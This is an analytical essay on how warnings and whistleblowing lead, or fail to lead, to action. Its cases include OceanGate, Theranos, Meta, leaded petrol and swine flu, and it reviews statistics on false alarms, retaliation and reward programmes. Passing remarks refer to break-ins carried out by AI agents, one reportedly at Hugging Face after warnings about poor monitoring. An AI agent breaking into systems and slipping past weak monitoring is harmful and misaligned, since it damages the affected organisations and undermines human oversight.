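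Court papers that became public in November 2025 describe a similar study inside Meta (called Facebook until October 2021). According to the school districts suing the company, people who stopped using Facebook for a week in 2020 reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and the company then ended the project. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. People who know they have given up Facebook may expect to feel better, which is a real weakness, but Allcott and his colleagues published a study with the same weakness.

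Within two weeks of the first stories, and without any new law, Facebook made its quickest concession by suspending its plans for a version of Instagram for children under 13. Legislation took much longer, and most of it passed outside the United States.

The European Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, nine months before the disclosures. Since August 2023 the act has required the largest platforms to assess the risks they pose, including those to minors, and to submit to yearly independent audits. Britain published a draft of its Online Safety Act in May 2021, Haugen testified on it that October, and Parliament passed it in 2023. Its duties to protect children took effect in July 2025, almost four years after her disclosures. Haugen may have helped to strengthen or speed up both laws, but she did not start either. California passed a law on the design of online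 services for children in 2022, and a federal judge blocked it a year later, finding that it probably violated the right to free speech. The US Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House didn't vote on it before that Congress ended.

In September 2025 a group of current and former Meta employees gave Congress documents about the company's research on virtual reality. They alleged that after Haugen's disclosures, Meta's lawyers began screening, editing and sometimes blocking studies of risks to children. Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher, described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said strangers in virtual reality had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn said a manager ordered the recording and written notes deleted. Meta called the allegations a few examples stitched together to fit a false narrative. It said it had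 approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since 2022, and that privacy laws require companies to delete data collected from young children without a parent's consent.

A privacy law might explain why Meta deleted a recording of a child, but it is a poorer explanation for removing every written trace of an allegation, if that is what happened. The number of approved studies doesn't show whether the employees are right, because their complaint was about what the lawyers kept out of those studies. If they are right, Haugen's disclosures had a bad side effect, because Facebook suffered for having studied a problem and learned to study such problems less openly. AI companies have the same incentive to avoid studying problems when they decide which dangerous abilities to test for. A legal duty to run the tests would weaken that incentive, because a company could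 no longer protect itself by not testing.

### A standard and the power to inspect

| Case | Warning | Rule that applied | Body able to act | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OceanGate | Unsafe parts and an untested hull | Outdated passenger rules, which the company evaded; a ban on retaliation | Coast Guard for the vessel, OSHA for the dismissal | Over five years from report to accident | Five deaths; neither agency had intervened |
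| Uber | Frequent accidents, poorly trained drivers | Ordinary traffic law; no testing permit | Uber itself; Arizona could suspend tests | Five days from email to crash | One death, then a suspension |
| Theranos | Unreliable blood tests | Federal laboratory standards | CMS | Nine and a half months from complaint to sanctions | Laboratory closed |
| Facebook | Harm to some teenagers | None on the harm itself; investor-protection law | SEC, for false statements only | About two years to the first binding duties in Europe | New laws in Europe; little from Congress |
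| Meta's virtual reality | Suppressed research on risks to children | Privacy law; no general duty to do the research | No single body | A Senate hearing within days | Unresolved |

The table suggests that a warning works when some authority has both a standard to judge it by and the power to inspect. A standard turns the dispute into one that an inspector can settle. Rush and Lochridge could argue for two hours about how much testing a hull needed, but an inspector could check whether Theranos had qualified staff and accurate records. The power to inspect lets the authority check the facts itself instead of relying on the insider or the company. Theranos fits this hypothesis well, as do Uber in Arizona, where the state had neither a standard nor any information, and Facebook in the United States.

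OceanGate does not fit the idea of a regulatory gap well. The Coast Guard had rules for passenger submersibles, could inspect them, and had jurisdiction because the two hulls made 26 dives in Washington State waters. OSHA had a clear rule against retaliation and an open complaint. But an email never arrived, and no investigator had time to read the file. The Theranos case itself includes two more failures, the 2013 inspection and Shultz's 2014 complaint.

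The SEC received six substantive complaints about the investment manager Bernard Madoff between 1992 and 2008, its inspector general found in 2009. The agency could enforce laws against fraud and demand records, and its staff examined or investigated Madoff's business five times. They still missed the largest Ponzi scheme in history, partly because they didn't check with outside parties whether the trades existed. The most persistent complainant, Harry Markopolos, was an analyst at another firm rather than an insider, but the SEC would have had the same powers if he had worked for Madoff.

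The cases better support a weaker hypothesis, that a standard and inspectors make it more likely that someone will act on a warning but come nowhere near guaranteeing it. The original hypothesis is probably true if we add that the authority must also be competent, well staffed and paying attention, but with enough conditions of this kind, no failure could count against it.

Warnings can also succeed without a regulator. OceanGate's engineering director delayed the Titan because Rush wanted his approval, and bad publicity made Facebook suspend its plans for younger children. Both methods are unreliable, since Rush could get rid of the engineer and Facebook could resume its plans once reporters lost interest. But they worked within weeks, faster than CMS did with its regulatory powers.

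Like the scientists' warnings, these cases are a poor sample, because most became famous when something went badly wrong. They can show how a sound warning can fail to lead to action, but not how often an agency that acted on every warning would shut down something harmless.

For frontier AI, the hypothesis favours the European Commission over California. The Commission can evaluate a model against legal duties, while California's SB 53 lets companies write most of their own standards, and the state sends no inspectors to check on them. The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in were in much the same position as Miller, because they told the people who could fix the problem fastest, and those people were in a hurry. An outside inspector would have been a useful second person to warn, but the Commission's enforcement powers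 did not begin until twelve days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

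## Collections of past warnings: how often the alarm was right

Many of the warnings described so far, such as David Lochridge's about the Titan, are famous because something went wrong. Judging all warnings by the famous ones can greatly overstate how often warnings are right, an error statisticians call survivorship bias. Suppose experts issue 100 warnings, of which 20 are right, and historians write about 18 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. Someone who reads about all 26 will think that 69% of warnings are right, when the true figure is 20%.

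Authors also choose cases to make a point. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two volumes compiled to show the harm that neglecting the precautionary principle can cause. Every case study in the first volume, from 2001, was a missed warning. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but say they received no suitable ones. Geoffrey Kabat, an epidemiologist, instead collected exaggerated alarms in a book reviewed in Science News' *Hyping Health Risks*. He criticised the evidence that radon and second-hand smoke cause lung cancer, while the agency's 2013 volume classes both as real risks.

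Neither type of book can show how often alarms are right. Two studies came closer by judging cases that other people had picked.

### Eighty-eight alleged cases of needless regulation

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner looked for cases in which regulators had acted against a danger that did not exist. They read the literature and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 examples of regulation that somebody had called needless.

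They counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if regulators had suspected a risk and taken measures to reduce it, and later science gave at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. They took that phrase from the UN's climate panel, which uses it for 67% to 95% confidence. To judge each case, they consulted reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then national agencies, then journals. When expert panels disagreed, they usually did not count the case as a false positive.

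| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power, where they ignored waste |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites, which prevent botulism in cured meat but can form carcinogens |
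| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner concluded that the fear of false positives is "misplaced", but their 4 cases in 88 do not show that only 5% of alarms are false. The scare over the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine was a false alarm, yet it is not one of the four because no government restricted the vaccine. It began with a 1998 study of 12 children, and large studies later found no link between the vaccine and autism. The scare did harm because fewer British parents had their children vaccinated.

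The 32 undecided cases are a bigger problem. Scientists can rarely prove that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner themselves mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. Under a definition that requires confident evidence of no harm, a false alarm can stay "undecided" for decades. The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of the precautionary principle, made a similar complaint on the Cambridge Network website, calling the confidence ratings subjective and objecting that genetically modified crops were still on the undecided list.

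The number of real risks is also in dispute. The chapter builds on an earlier article by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007) replied in *Regulatory False Positives* that the article labelled highly uncertain risks "real" by, for example, treating deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proof of cause and effect. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently, and published the full list so that anyone could try.

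Even if all 28 risks the study counts as real are real, the number of false alarms could rise from 4 to 47, or 53% of the total, if every undecided case and every unregulated alarm proved false. The study gives better evidence about the critics of regulation, whose lists of overreactions included damage to the ozone layer, global warming and PCBs (toxic industrial chemicals).

It also can't show what would happen if regulators became more cautious. Hansen and Tickner point out that American and European agencies must meet high legal and scientific standards before they act. Agencies that act only on strong evidence will make few needless rules. Early regulation of AI would mean acting on weaker evidence, so the rate of mistakes would presumably be higher.

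### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

One of the four accepted cases began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught flu. One died after a forced march. The virus was a new strain that resembled the one that caused the pandemic of 1918–19, which killed 40 to 50 million people. New strains had typically appeared in small numbers late in one flu season and returned as an epidemic in the next. Some scientists also believed that major epidemics occurred roughly every eleven years, and that virulent strains returned after sixty or seventy years.

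In March advisers to the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, favoured vaccinating the whole country. One suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the virus reappeared. The minutes record no real discussion of it, though some members reportedly dismissed the idea during a break because distribution would take too long. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million, saying "I would rather be ahead of the curve than behind it."

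Two studies soon suggested that the virus was mild. British researchers gave it to six volunteers, and four developed minor symptoms. The programme went ahead anyway, and about 40 million Americans received the vaccine. By mid-December the CDC had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, six of them fatal. The disorder was several times more common among vaccinated people, and the CDC suspended the programme. Swine flu did not return that winter. The government spent more than $100 million on the vaccinations and probably about as much again on the lawsuits that followed.

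The alarm was false, but the decision to prepare was reasonable. Officials had estimates that the 1968 pandemic cost the country $3.9 billion. If a vaccine could prevent a loss of that size, it was worth spending $135 million on one as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 3.5%. Injecting people before the virus came back is harder to defend than storing the vaccine, because nobody can undo an injection. The advisers who wanted to hurry did have a precedent in 1957, when doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses by the time massive outbreaks began.

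### Thirty-one health alarms from 1948 to 1971

*True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), by Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University, used a sample with less survivorship bias. In the 1970s a team led by Edward Lawless identified more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology had alarmed part of the public, and studied 45 of them in detail. Lawless published the results in 1977, when the outcome of many of the disputes was still unknown. Mazur took 31 of the health alarms and judged them with about thirty more years of evidence. They included thalidomide, asbestos, mercury pollution and oral contraceptives, according to Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?*.

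Mazur judged 18 of the 31 alarms (58%) true and 13 false. He also recorded who first raised each alarm, what biases its main supporters had, and how the media covered it. He wanted to know whether a careful reader could have told the true alarms from the false ones at the start.

A reader could, to some extent, tell true alarms from false ones. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the book in *Resources*, alarms were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from a government official or a campaign group. They were also more often true when they appeared on their own than when the news was already full of other health scares. The amount of coverage didn't help to distinguish them, since alarms that journalists or campaigners had hyped were as likely to be true as the rest.

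Mazur's two clues would have counted against Rachel Carson's attack on the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring* (1962), arguably the most important environmental warning of the period. Carson had scientific training but wrote as a journalist and citizen, and her readers had recently lived through the thalidomide disaster and a scare about weedkiller on cranberries.

The 58% is a rough figure. Even with a random sample of 31 alarms, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. This sample was not random. Lawless's team considered only stories that had reached the popular news and left out workplace hazards, so a quiet internal warning like Lochridge's would not have qualified.

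Researchers can also disagree about the same alarm. The review in Resources calls the cranberry scare of 1959 a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner list it as undecided. The National Academies object more generally to sorting hazards into true and false, arguing that most real decisions are about how harmful something is and at what dose.

### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors (GM) wanted to sell more powerful engines, but these engines "knocked" because the petrol ignited too soon. GM's chief chemist, Thomas Midgley, discovered that adding tetraethyl lead prevented this. Physicians had known since Roman times that lead damages the mind. In 1922 Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger at street level on busy roads. The head of the service, the Surgeon General, asked GM about the danger. Midgley replied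 that the company had given it "very serious consideration", though it had done no experiments, and that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect.

This history comes mainly from Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, another chapter of the agency's 2013 volume. Herbert Needleman's research later helped end the use of leaded petrol, and the industry attacked his character for it, so he is not a neutral historian. But many of the most damaging passages are quotations from the people involved.

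GM paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test its lead additive for petrol on animals. The Ethyl Corporation, which GM and its partners had set up to make the additive, could comment on and approve drafts before publication. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, refused to join the study because GM was paying for it. In October 1924, five workers who handled the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died within about a week, and 35 others had severe symptoms. New York State banned leaded petrol. The Bureau of Mines promptly published its finding that the public was in no danger. Critics, including the Surgeon General, answered that the bureau had tested too few animals for too short a time.

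The Surgeon General called a conference for May 1925. Industry speakers blamed the deaths on careless workers. They also said there was no evidence of harm to the public, which was true because nobody had properly looked for it. Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God". The meeting lasted less than seven hours and barely touched on alternatives. Midgley had promoted a blend of petrol and alcohol in 1921, but he had estimated that alcohol made from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon, which gave the industry an economic reason to prefer lead.

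Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists examined 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers over seven months. The committee reported in 1926 that there were "at present" no good grounds for a ban. It added that longer exposure might still cause chronic disease and that the government must continue the research, but the government never did. The historians David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz conclude in *'Gift of God'* that officials and scientists came under pressure to play down the hazard for the sake of the growing oil and car industries.

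For the next forty years the industry conducted and paid for all the studies of the additive. Its leading expert, Robert Kehoe, found lead even in workers who did not handle it, and later in Mexican farmers living far from any factory. He concluded that lead in the body was natural and therefore harmless. Independent scientists would have struggled to prove him wrong, because equipment for measuring very small amounts of lead became widely available only in the late 1960s and early 1970s, according to *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*.

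In 1965 Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had learned to measure tiny traces of lead while working out the age of the Earth, argued that Kehoe had mistaken common lead levels for natural ones. Patterson and his colleagues found that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. After Patterson turned down research money from Ethyl, the Public Health Service did not renew his contract.

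The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first proposed limiting lead in petrol on health grounds in February 1972. Few scientists would publicly support the proposal, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*. The agency issued its rule in December 1973 and won the final court case over it in 1976. By then GM no longer owned Ethyl and was fitting its cars with catalytic converters, which lead ruins. From 1976 to 1980, the amount of lead in American petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. A 1985 EPA study, cited by Type Investigations (2000), estimated that lead-related heart disease had killed as many as 5,000 Americans a year before the phase-out.

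Henderson was right that the additive was poisonous and that action would be delayed. The committee's verdict was defensible on the evidence it had, and its members described the research that could have overturned it. A law requiring independent follow-up studies as a condition of sale might have shortened the delay by several decades without a ban in 1926.

### From a base rate to a single warning

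The base rate for a type of warning is the share of such warnings that turn out to be true. It gives a starting estimate for a new warning before anyone examines the details. Suppose that one alarm in three is true, which is about the share of the 88 cases that Hansen and Tickner classed as real risks. Suppose also that some feature, such as coming from a recognised research institution, appears in 60% of true alarms and 30% of false ones.

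Out of 90 alarms, 30 are then true and 60 are false. The feature appears in 18 of the true alarms and 18 of the false ones, so an alarm that has it is true half the time. Of the 54 alarms without it, 12 are true, or 22%. A quicker way to calculate the effect of the feature is to use odds. The feature is twice as common among true alarms as among false ones, so its presence doubles the odds that an alarm is true, from 1:2 to 1:1.

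| Base rate | Chance that an alarm with the feature is true | Chance that an alarm without it is true |
|---|---|---|
| 58% (Mazur's sample) | 73% | 44% |
| 33% | 50% | 22% |
| 5% | 10% | 3% |

The starting figure matters more than the feature. Someone who starts at 5% and finds the feature is still far less worried than someone who starts at 58% and doesn't.

The factor of two is invented, and a sample of 31 is too small to estimate the real one precisely. If a feature appeared in 12 of Mazur's 18 true alarms and 4 of the 13 false ones, it would be 2.2 times as common among the true ones. If he had coded two alarms in each group differently, the counts could be 10 and 6, and the ratio would drop to 1.2. A reader also can't simply multiply by two for each clue, because Mazur's two clues may partly measure the same thing. They would if research institutions publish at a steady pace while campaigners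 speak up during scares.

Even a low probability can justify acting. In the earlier example where a late rule averts half the loss, the threshold for acting was about 9%, so the 10% in the table's bottom row would just pass it. The National Academies summarise a similar argument by the economist Talbot Page, that "at least a reasonable doubt" about safety may be enough when the possible harm is many times larger than the benefit.

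### Whether health alarms are a fair comparison for AI

Most of the alarms in these collections were about a substance or product that people were already using. Researchers could test it on animals and compare people with more and less exposure to it. Lead also affects the body the same way today as it did in 1925, whereas AI companies replace their best models within months. If regulators waited thirty years for hindsight, they would learn about models that nobody had used for decades.

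The comparison works best for narrow claims about what a model can do. If a researcher warns that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, other experts can test that claim, much as toxicologists test a chemical. Mazur's 58% is a defensible but rough starting point for such claims.

Collections of past warnings are least useful for judging predictions that AI will cause human extinction. No collection could include an extinction warning that came true, because nobody would be left to compile it. The failure of every past prediction of extinction is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. It is still some evidence, because survivors would have recorded a technology that killed half of humanity, and no such record exists.

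Mazur's clues also apply poorly to AI. A safety researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI works at something like a recognised research institution, but it is also the company that sells the product. In the 1920s, scientists at the company selling the product offered reassurances, which were weak evidence because they were to be expected. A warning from inside the company is more surprising and deserves more weight, unless alarm helps sales. The AI warnings of September 2026 also came during a general panic, which Mazur would count against them. But Mazur's clue concerns scares about other hazards, and this panic was partly a reaction to real break-ins by AI agents.

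Neither collection includes events like the break-ins, because both are assessments of people's claims. AI Impacts, a research group, lists a definition of "warning sign" that covers any event that increases concern about an existential risk, and a definition of "warning shot" that requires a global catastrophe. The break-ins were warning signs under these definitions. Nobody has established how often such signs come before something much worse.

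The year 2000 computer problem shows how hard it would be to compile a record of how often warnings were right. In the 1990s experts warned that many computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Programmers spent years on repairs, and very little failed. People still argue over whether the repairs prevented serious failures or the warning was an expensive false alarm.

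## Statistics, experiments and surveys on whistleblowers

Collections of past warnings show how often the warnings were right, but they contain little about the people who gave them. An employee considering reporting a danger also needs to know how often employers punish people who report and how often anyone acts on the reports. Researchers have partial answers, mostly from people who reported fraud.

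### How often employers retaliate

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) studies 30 cases drawn at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Beri usually spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields about the person, the wrongdoing and what followed.

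At least 17 of the 30 people suffered retaliation, and another three may have (57–67%). Harassment was the most common form (27–37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20–30%). At least four people received death threats. Speaking up harmed the person's career in 43–57% of cases, made little difference in 23–40% and helped in 17–30%. Erin Brockovich, who exposed pollution by a Californian utility, received $2.5 million and became a well-known campaigner, but she had never worked for the company.

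With a sample of only thirty, the true rate of retaliation among the people on those lists could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, even if nothing else were wrong with the sample. A bigger problem is survivorship bias, which also affects the collections of past warnings. A dismissal makes a good news story, so the lists may greatly overstate how often employers retaliate. They could also understate it if employers silence some of the people they dismiss.

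The dataset is even less useful for estimating how often reports succeed. Beri and Baker acknowledge that it includes only people who "tipped successfully", and a success rate can't be calculated without counting unsuccessful reports too. The dataset also can't show why reports succeeded. If most successful whistleblowers had kept documents, for example, we would still need to know how many unsuccessful ones had done the same. Their idea of success also seems fairly loose. They describe an unsuccessful report as one that had no effect on the wrongdoing, yet the 30 cases include David Lochridge, whose complaint about the Titan led neither agency to intervene before the submersible imploded.

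A better method is to survey a whole workforce and ask who saw wrongdoing, who reported it and what happened next. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which protects federal employees from unfair treatment, did this in 1992 and 2010. The board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) compares the results. In both surveys, about a third of the employees who thought others had identified them as the source of a report said they had suffered reprisals or been threatened with them. These are employees' own perceptions, and federal employees usually have more job security than staff at a private company. Still, a third is probably a better starting estimate than 57–67% for an ordinary report that never makes the news.

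### Who exposes fraud, and whom they tell first

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They began with shareholder lawsuits and removed the weak ones, such as those that judges dismissed or companies settled for less than $3 million. That left 216 alleged frauds. For each, they read about 800 news articles to work out who first brought it to light.

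Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10% and the SEC only 7%. This supports the idea that insiders often know things that official watchdogs miss, but most of the frauds came to light in other ways. Dyck and colleagues are stricter than newspapers about who counts as having exposed a fraud. They credit the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal with exposing the energy company Enron, because its reporting came before the disclosures of Sherron Watkins, whom the press usually calls the Enron whistleblower.

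The 17% may be too low, since some of the journalists and analysts may have had secret tips from employees. The study also covers only exposed frauds and doesn't count employees who knew of a fraud and kept quiet, so it can't show how likely an insider is to speak up.

Employees remained anonymous in 45% of the cases they exposed. Among the cases with a named employee, 82% involved an allegation that the person had been fired, quit under pressure or been given significantly different duties. Dyck and colleagues did not check whether each allegation was true, and employees who suffered no retaliation had less reason to go public by name.

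*Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) reports interviews with 26 of the 42 whistleblowers identified in 17 federal cases that drug companies settled between 2001 and 2009. The interviews usually lasted about 40 minutes. All the whistleblowers had used the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraudulent bills and keep part of the money recovered.

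Twenty-two of the 26 whistleblowers had worked for the company they accused. Eighteen of these insiders had first tried to solve the problem internally, and 12 said superiors had dismissed their complaints and told them to follow orders. Eighteen also reported pressure from the company, though this pressure was often hard to prove. After one salesperson complained, managers changed the salesperson's territory and assigned more difficult doctors. The cases took almost five years on average, and 13 people had health problems they linked to the stress. Only two of the 22 insiders still worked in the drug industry after the settlement. Of all 26 whistleblowers, 22 still felt that what they had done was important.

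Lawyers for the industry complained on the Drug and Device Law Blog (2010) that this "study" was just a summary of conversations with 26 people. Interviews are a reasonable way to learn what a long lawsuit is like for the person who starts it. But the lawyers' criticism of the numbers is fair, because everyone in the sample had won money and was describing events from years earlier. As Kesselheim and colleagues point out, people whose cases failed probably had a worse time.

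All these studies suggest that insiders often raise concerns within their own organisation first. Half of the 30 people in Beri and Baker's dataset did, but at least 83% had gone outside by their last report. *Call on AI Companies*, a 2025 appeal by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), reports that about three-quarters of people who later received awards from the SEC had first raised their concerns internally. AIWI also collected the stories of six named and 16 anonymous whistleblowers from AI and other large technology companies, and found that most had done the same.

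This evidence makes it harder to dismiss outside whistleblowers as people who never gave their employer a chance. But it doesn't show that internal reporting usually fails, because an employee whose manager fixes the problem has no reason to call a regulator or a reporter, and so never enters these samples.

### Whether rewards bring out more reports

Employees exposed 41% of the health care frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, compared with 14% of the frauds in other industries. The government pays for much of American health care, so someone who reports fraud there has a better chance of a reward under the False Claims Act. The employees in their sample who won such cases received $46.7 million on average. The drug-industry whistleblowers received a median of $3 million after taxes and lawyers' fees. That is probably closer to what a typical winner can expect, because a few very large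 awards can pull up an average.

The difference between 41% and 14% remained after the researchers controlled for some other differences between industries. But nobody assigned rewards to industries at random, so health care staff may also speak up more because they worry about patients or because more of them see the bills. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the job protections Congress gave corporate whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect, though they had only about two years of data after the change.

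All 26 drug-industry whistleblowers said the prospect of money had not motivated them to sue. Beri and Baker found a moral motive in at least 87% of their cases, a grudge in at least 33% and a financial motive in 27%. People prefer to give noble reasons for what they do, so Beri and Baker compared accounts from several sources before assigning a motive. They also point out that only four of their 30 people had used a legal process that could have paid them. Money can't have motivated many of the others, since they had no payment on offer.

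Only six of the 26 people interviewed had set out to bring a False Claims Act case. The rest did so after seeing a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or after family or friends encouraged them to sue. The reward gives lawyers a reason to take such a case, so it can bring a fraud to light even if the client would have complained without being paid. This weakens the interviews' challenge to the health care figures.

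The SEC runs a similar programme for violations of securities law. If its sanctions in a case exceed $1 million, it pays 10% to 30% of what it collects to the people whose information led to the case.

| Fiscal year (ends 30 September) | People or awards | Total paid or awarded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 47 | over $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | over $60 million | $1.3 million |
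| 2026 | 65 | over $158 million | $2.4 million |

The 2024 figures are from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), and the 2026 figures are from Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026), an article for a law firm that represents whistleblowers. Three years are too few to confirm Smoak's view that the agency has become more "stingy", because a few very large awards can change a year's total. Shorter periods can mislead even more. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reported that the agency had rejected all 24 claims it decided in that quarter, but the agency made more awards that year than in either of the previous two.

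The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Dividing that by 48 award recipients gives a poor estimate of the success rate, about one tip in 560. Two people sent roughly 12,000 of the tips, and without them the ratio is closer to one in 310. Awards also tend to come years after the tips that earned them, and a useful tip earns nothing if the sanctions are too small. Still, most tips lead to no action, since the SEC filed only 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, as the SEC (2026) announced in November.

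Beri and Baker credit the programme with more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. To judge the effect of the rewards, we would also have to know how many of those cases the SEC would have found on its own or heard about from people who wanted no reward.

### Experiments on rewards, moral motives and false reports

An experiment can separate the effect of a reward from everything else that differs between industries. Typically, volunteers play the employees of an imaginary company, and some of them see a manager break a rule. The researchers offer a randomly chosen group a reward for reporting, then compare how many people report with and without the reward. According to Beri and Baker, Wallmeier's 2023 review of such experiments found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing.

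Some researchers worry that financial rewards "crowd out" moral motives. Someone who would have reported a danger out of conscience may hesitate if colleagues will think it was for the money. Wallmeier found conflicting evidence about this. In *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), Feldman and Lobel concluded from a survey experiment that money may be unnecessary, or even counterproductive, when people already find the misconduct morally offensive. But in a laboratory experiment for *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), Butler, Serra and Spagnolo found that rewards increased reporting and did little to weaken motives based on expected approval or disapproval from others.

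Volunteers in these experiments risk a small payment, while a real whistleblower may lose a career. The experiments are therefore better evidence that rewards encourage people to report wrongdoing than of how large a reward an AI researcher would need.

Rewards may also attract false reports. Beri and Baker argue, following the legal economist Yehonatan Givati, that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed. If regulators often fine innocent companies, a company has less reason to obey the law, because it can expect a fine either way.

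An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose an office receives 100 true reports and 900 false ones. Its investigators uphold 80% of the true reports and wrongly uphold 2% of the false ones, so they reach 80 correct findings against companies and 18 mistaken ones. A reward then doubles the true reports and triples the false ones. If the investigators remain equally careful, they reach 160 correct findings and 54 mistaken ones. If the extra work makes them careless and they uphold 5% of the false reports, the mistaken findings rise to 135, compared with 160 correct ones. The reward does much more good if the government also pays for more investigators.

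The evidence on false reports is mixed too. Dyck and colleagues concluded that rewards in health care had not led to too many frivolous lawsuits, but their 216 cases can't prove this alone because the researchers had removed weak lawsuits from the sample. In a 2020 laboratory experiment, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider found that giving employees easy protection from dismissal increased both true and false reports, and the false ones made prosecutors less willing to investigate. Stricter conditions for protection reduced the problem.

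A reward that depends on a fine would be a weak incentive under present AI law. Even 30% of the maximum penalty under California's SB 53 would be $300,000 per violation, far less than the equity Daniel Kokotajlo risked when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a higher percentage than the SEC does, unless the fines are large enough. But neither a higher percentage nor larger fines would help an insider who reports a regulatory gap, since there would be no fine to share.

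### What AI company staff know and expect

There is much less research on staff at frontier AI companies. With Coventry University, AIWI developed an anonymous survey that it is now running for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what employees know about raising concerns, what would stop them and how their company evaluates the concerns it receives. AIWI plans to publish a report on the results.

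The sampling is weak because employees choose whether to take part. Suppose that 200 of a company's 1,000 employees distrust its reporting channels. If 15% of those 200 answer the survey but only 5% of the other 800 do, 30 of the 70 respondents will distrust the channels. The survey result would be 43% distrust, when the true figure is 20%. The most frightened employees may also not respond, which would bias the result in the opposite direction.

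Anonymity makes it hard to check who is answering. AIWI plans to identify impostors by asking about details that only insiders at these companies would know and by looking for contradictory answers. It promises respondents "no metadata collection", but also says it will monitor metadata on how they complete the survey, so a nervous employee could reasonably be unsure which is true.

Most of the evidence about trust so far comes from interviews. *Call on AI Companies* quotes one insider who was "not well-informed" about the company's procedures and felt uncomfortable asking. Another expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal, much like what the drug-industry insiders described. AIWI published these remarks while campaigning for companies to release their whistleblowing policies, so it had a reason to choose worrying ones. The remarks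 show that some employees hold such views, but not how many.

Other facts make the distrust understandable. *Call on AI Companies* found that five of the six companies AIWI looked at in 2025 had not published their whistleblowing policies. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI's internal channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies which channels they offered. One listed only its human resources department and direct disclosure to an authority, while another also listed board members, a compliance or risk officer, its lawyers and an outside third party. These answers don't show whether staff know the channels exist or trust them enough to use them.

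The evidence on how insiders' expectations differ from other people's is slightly better. Anthropic surveyed its own staff and American adults in August 2026 and published a comparison, *The AI expectations gap*, in October. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, but 91% of the employees who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

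The disagreement was therefore mostly about how fast AI would improve. Working at Anthropic could give people better information about that. The gap could also arise because people who expect little from AI are less likely to apply there, and because employees who own shares have reason to be optimistic. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, but the proofs that AI systems produced that autumn suggest that the staff had the better forecast. This is a reason to take insiders seriously about the speed of progress, but a weaker reason to trust their predictions of extinction.

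### Expert opinion on protecting whistleblowers

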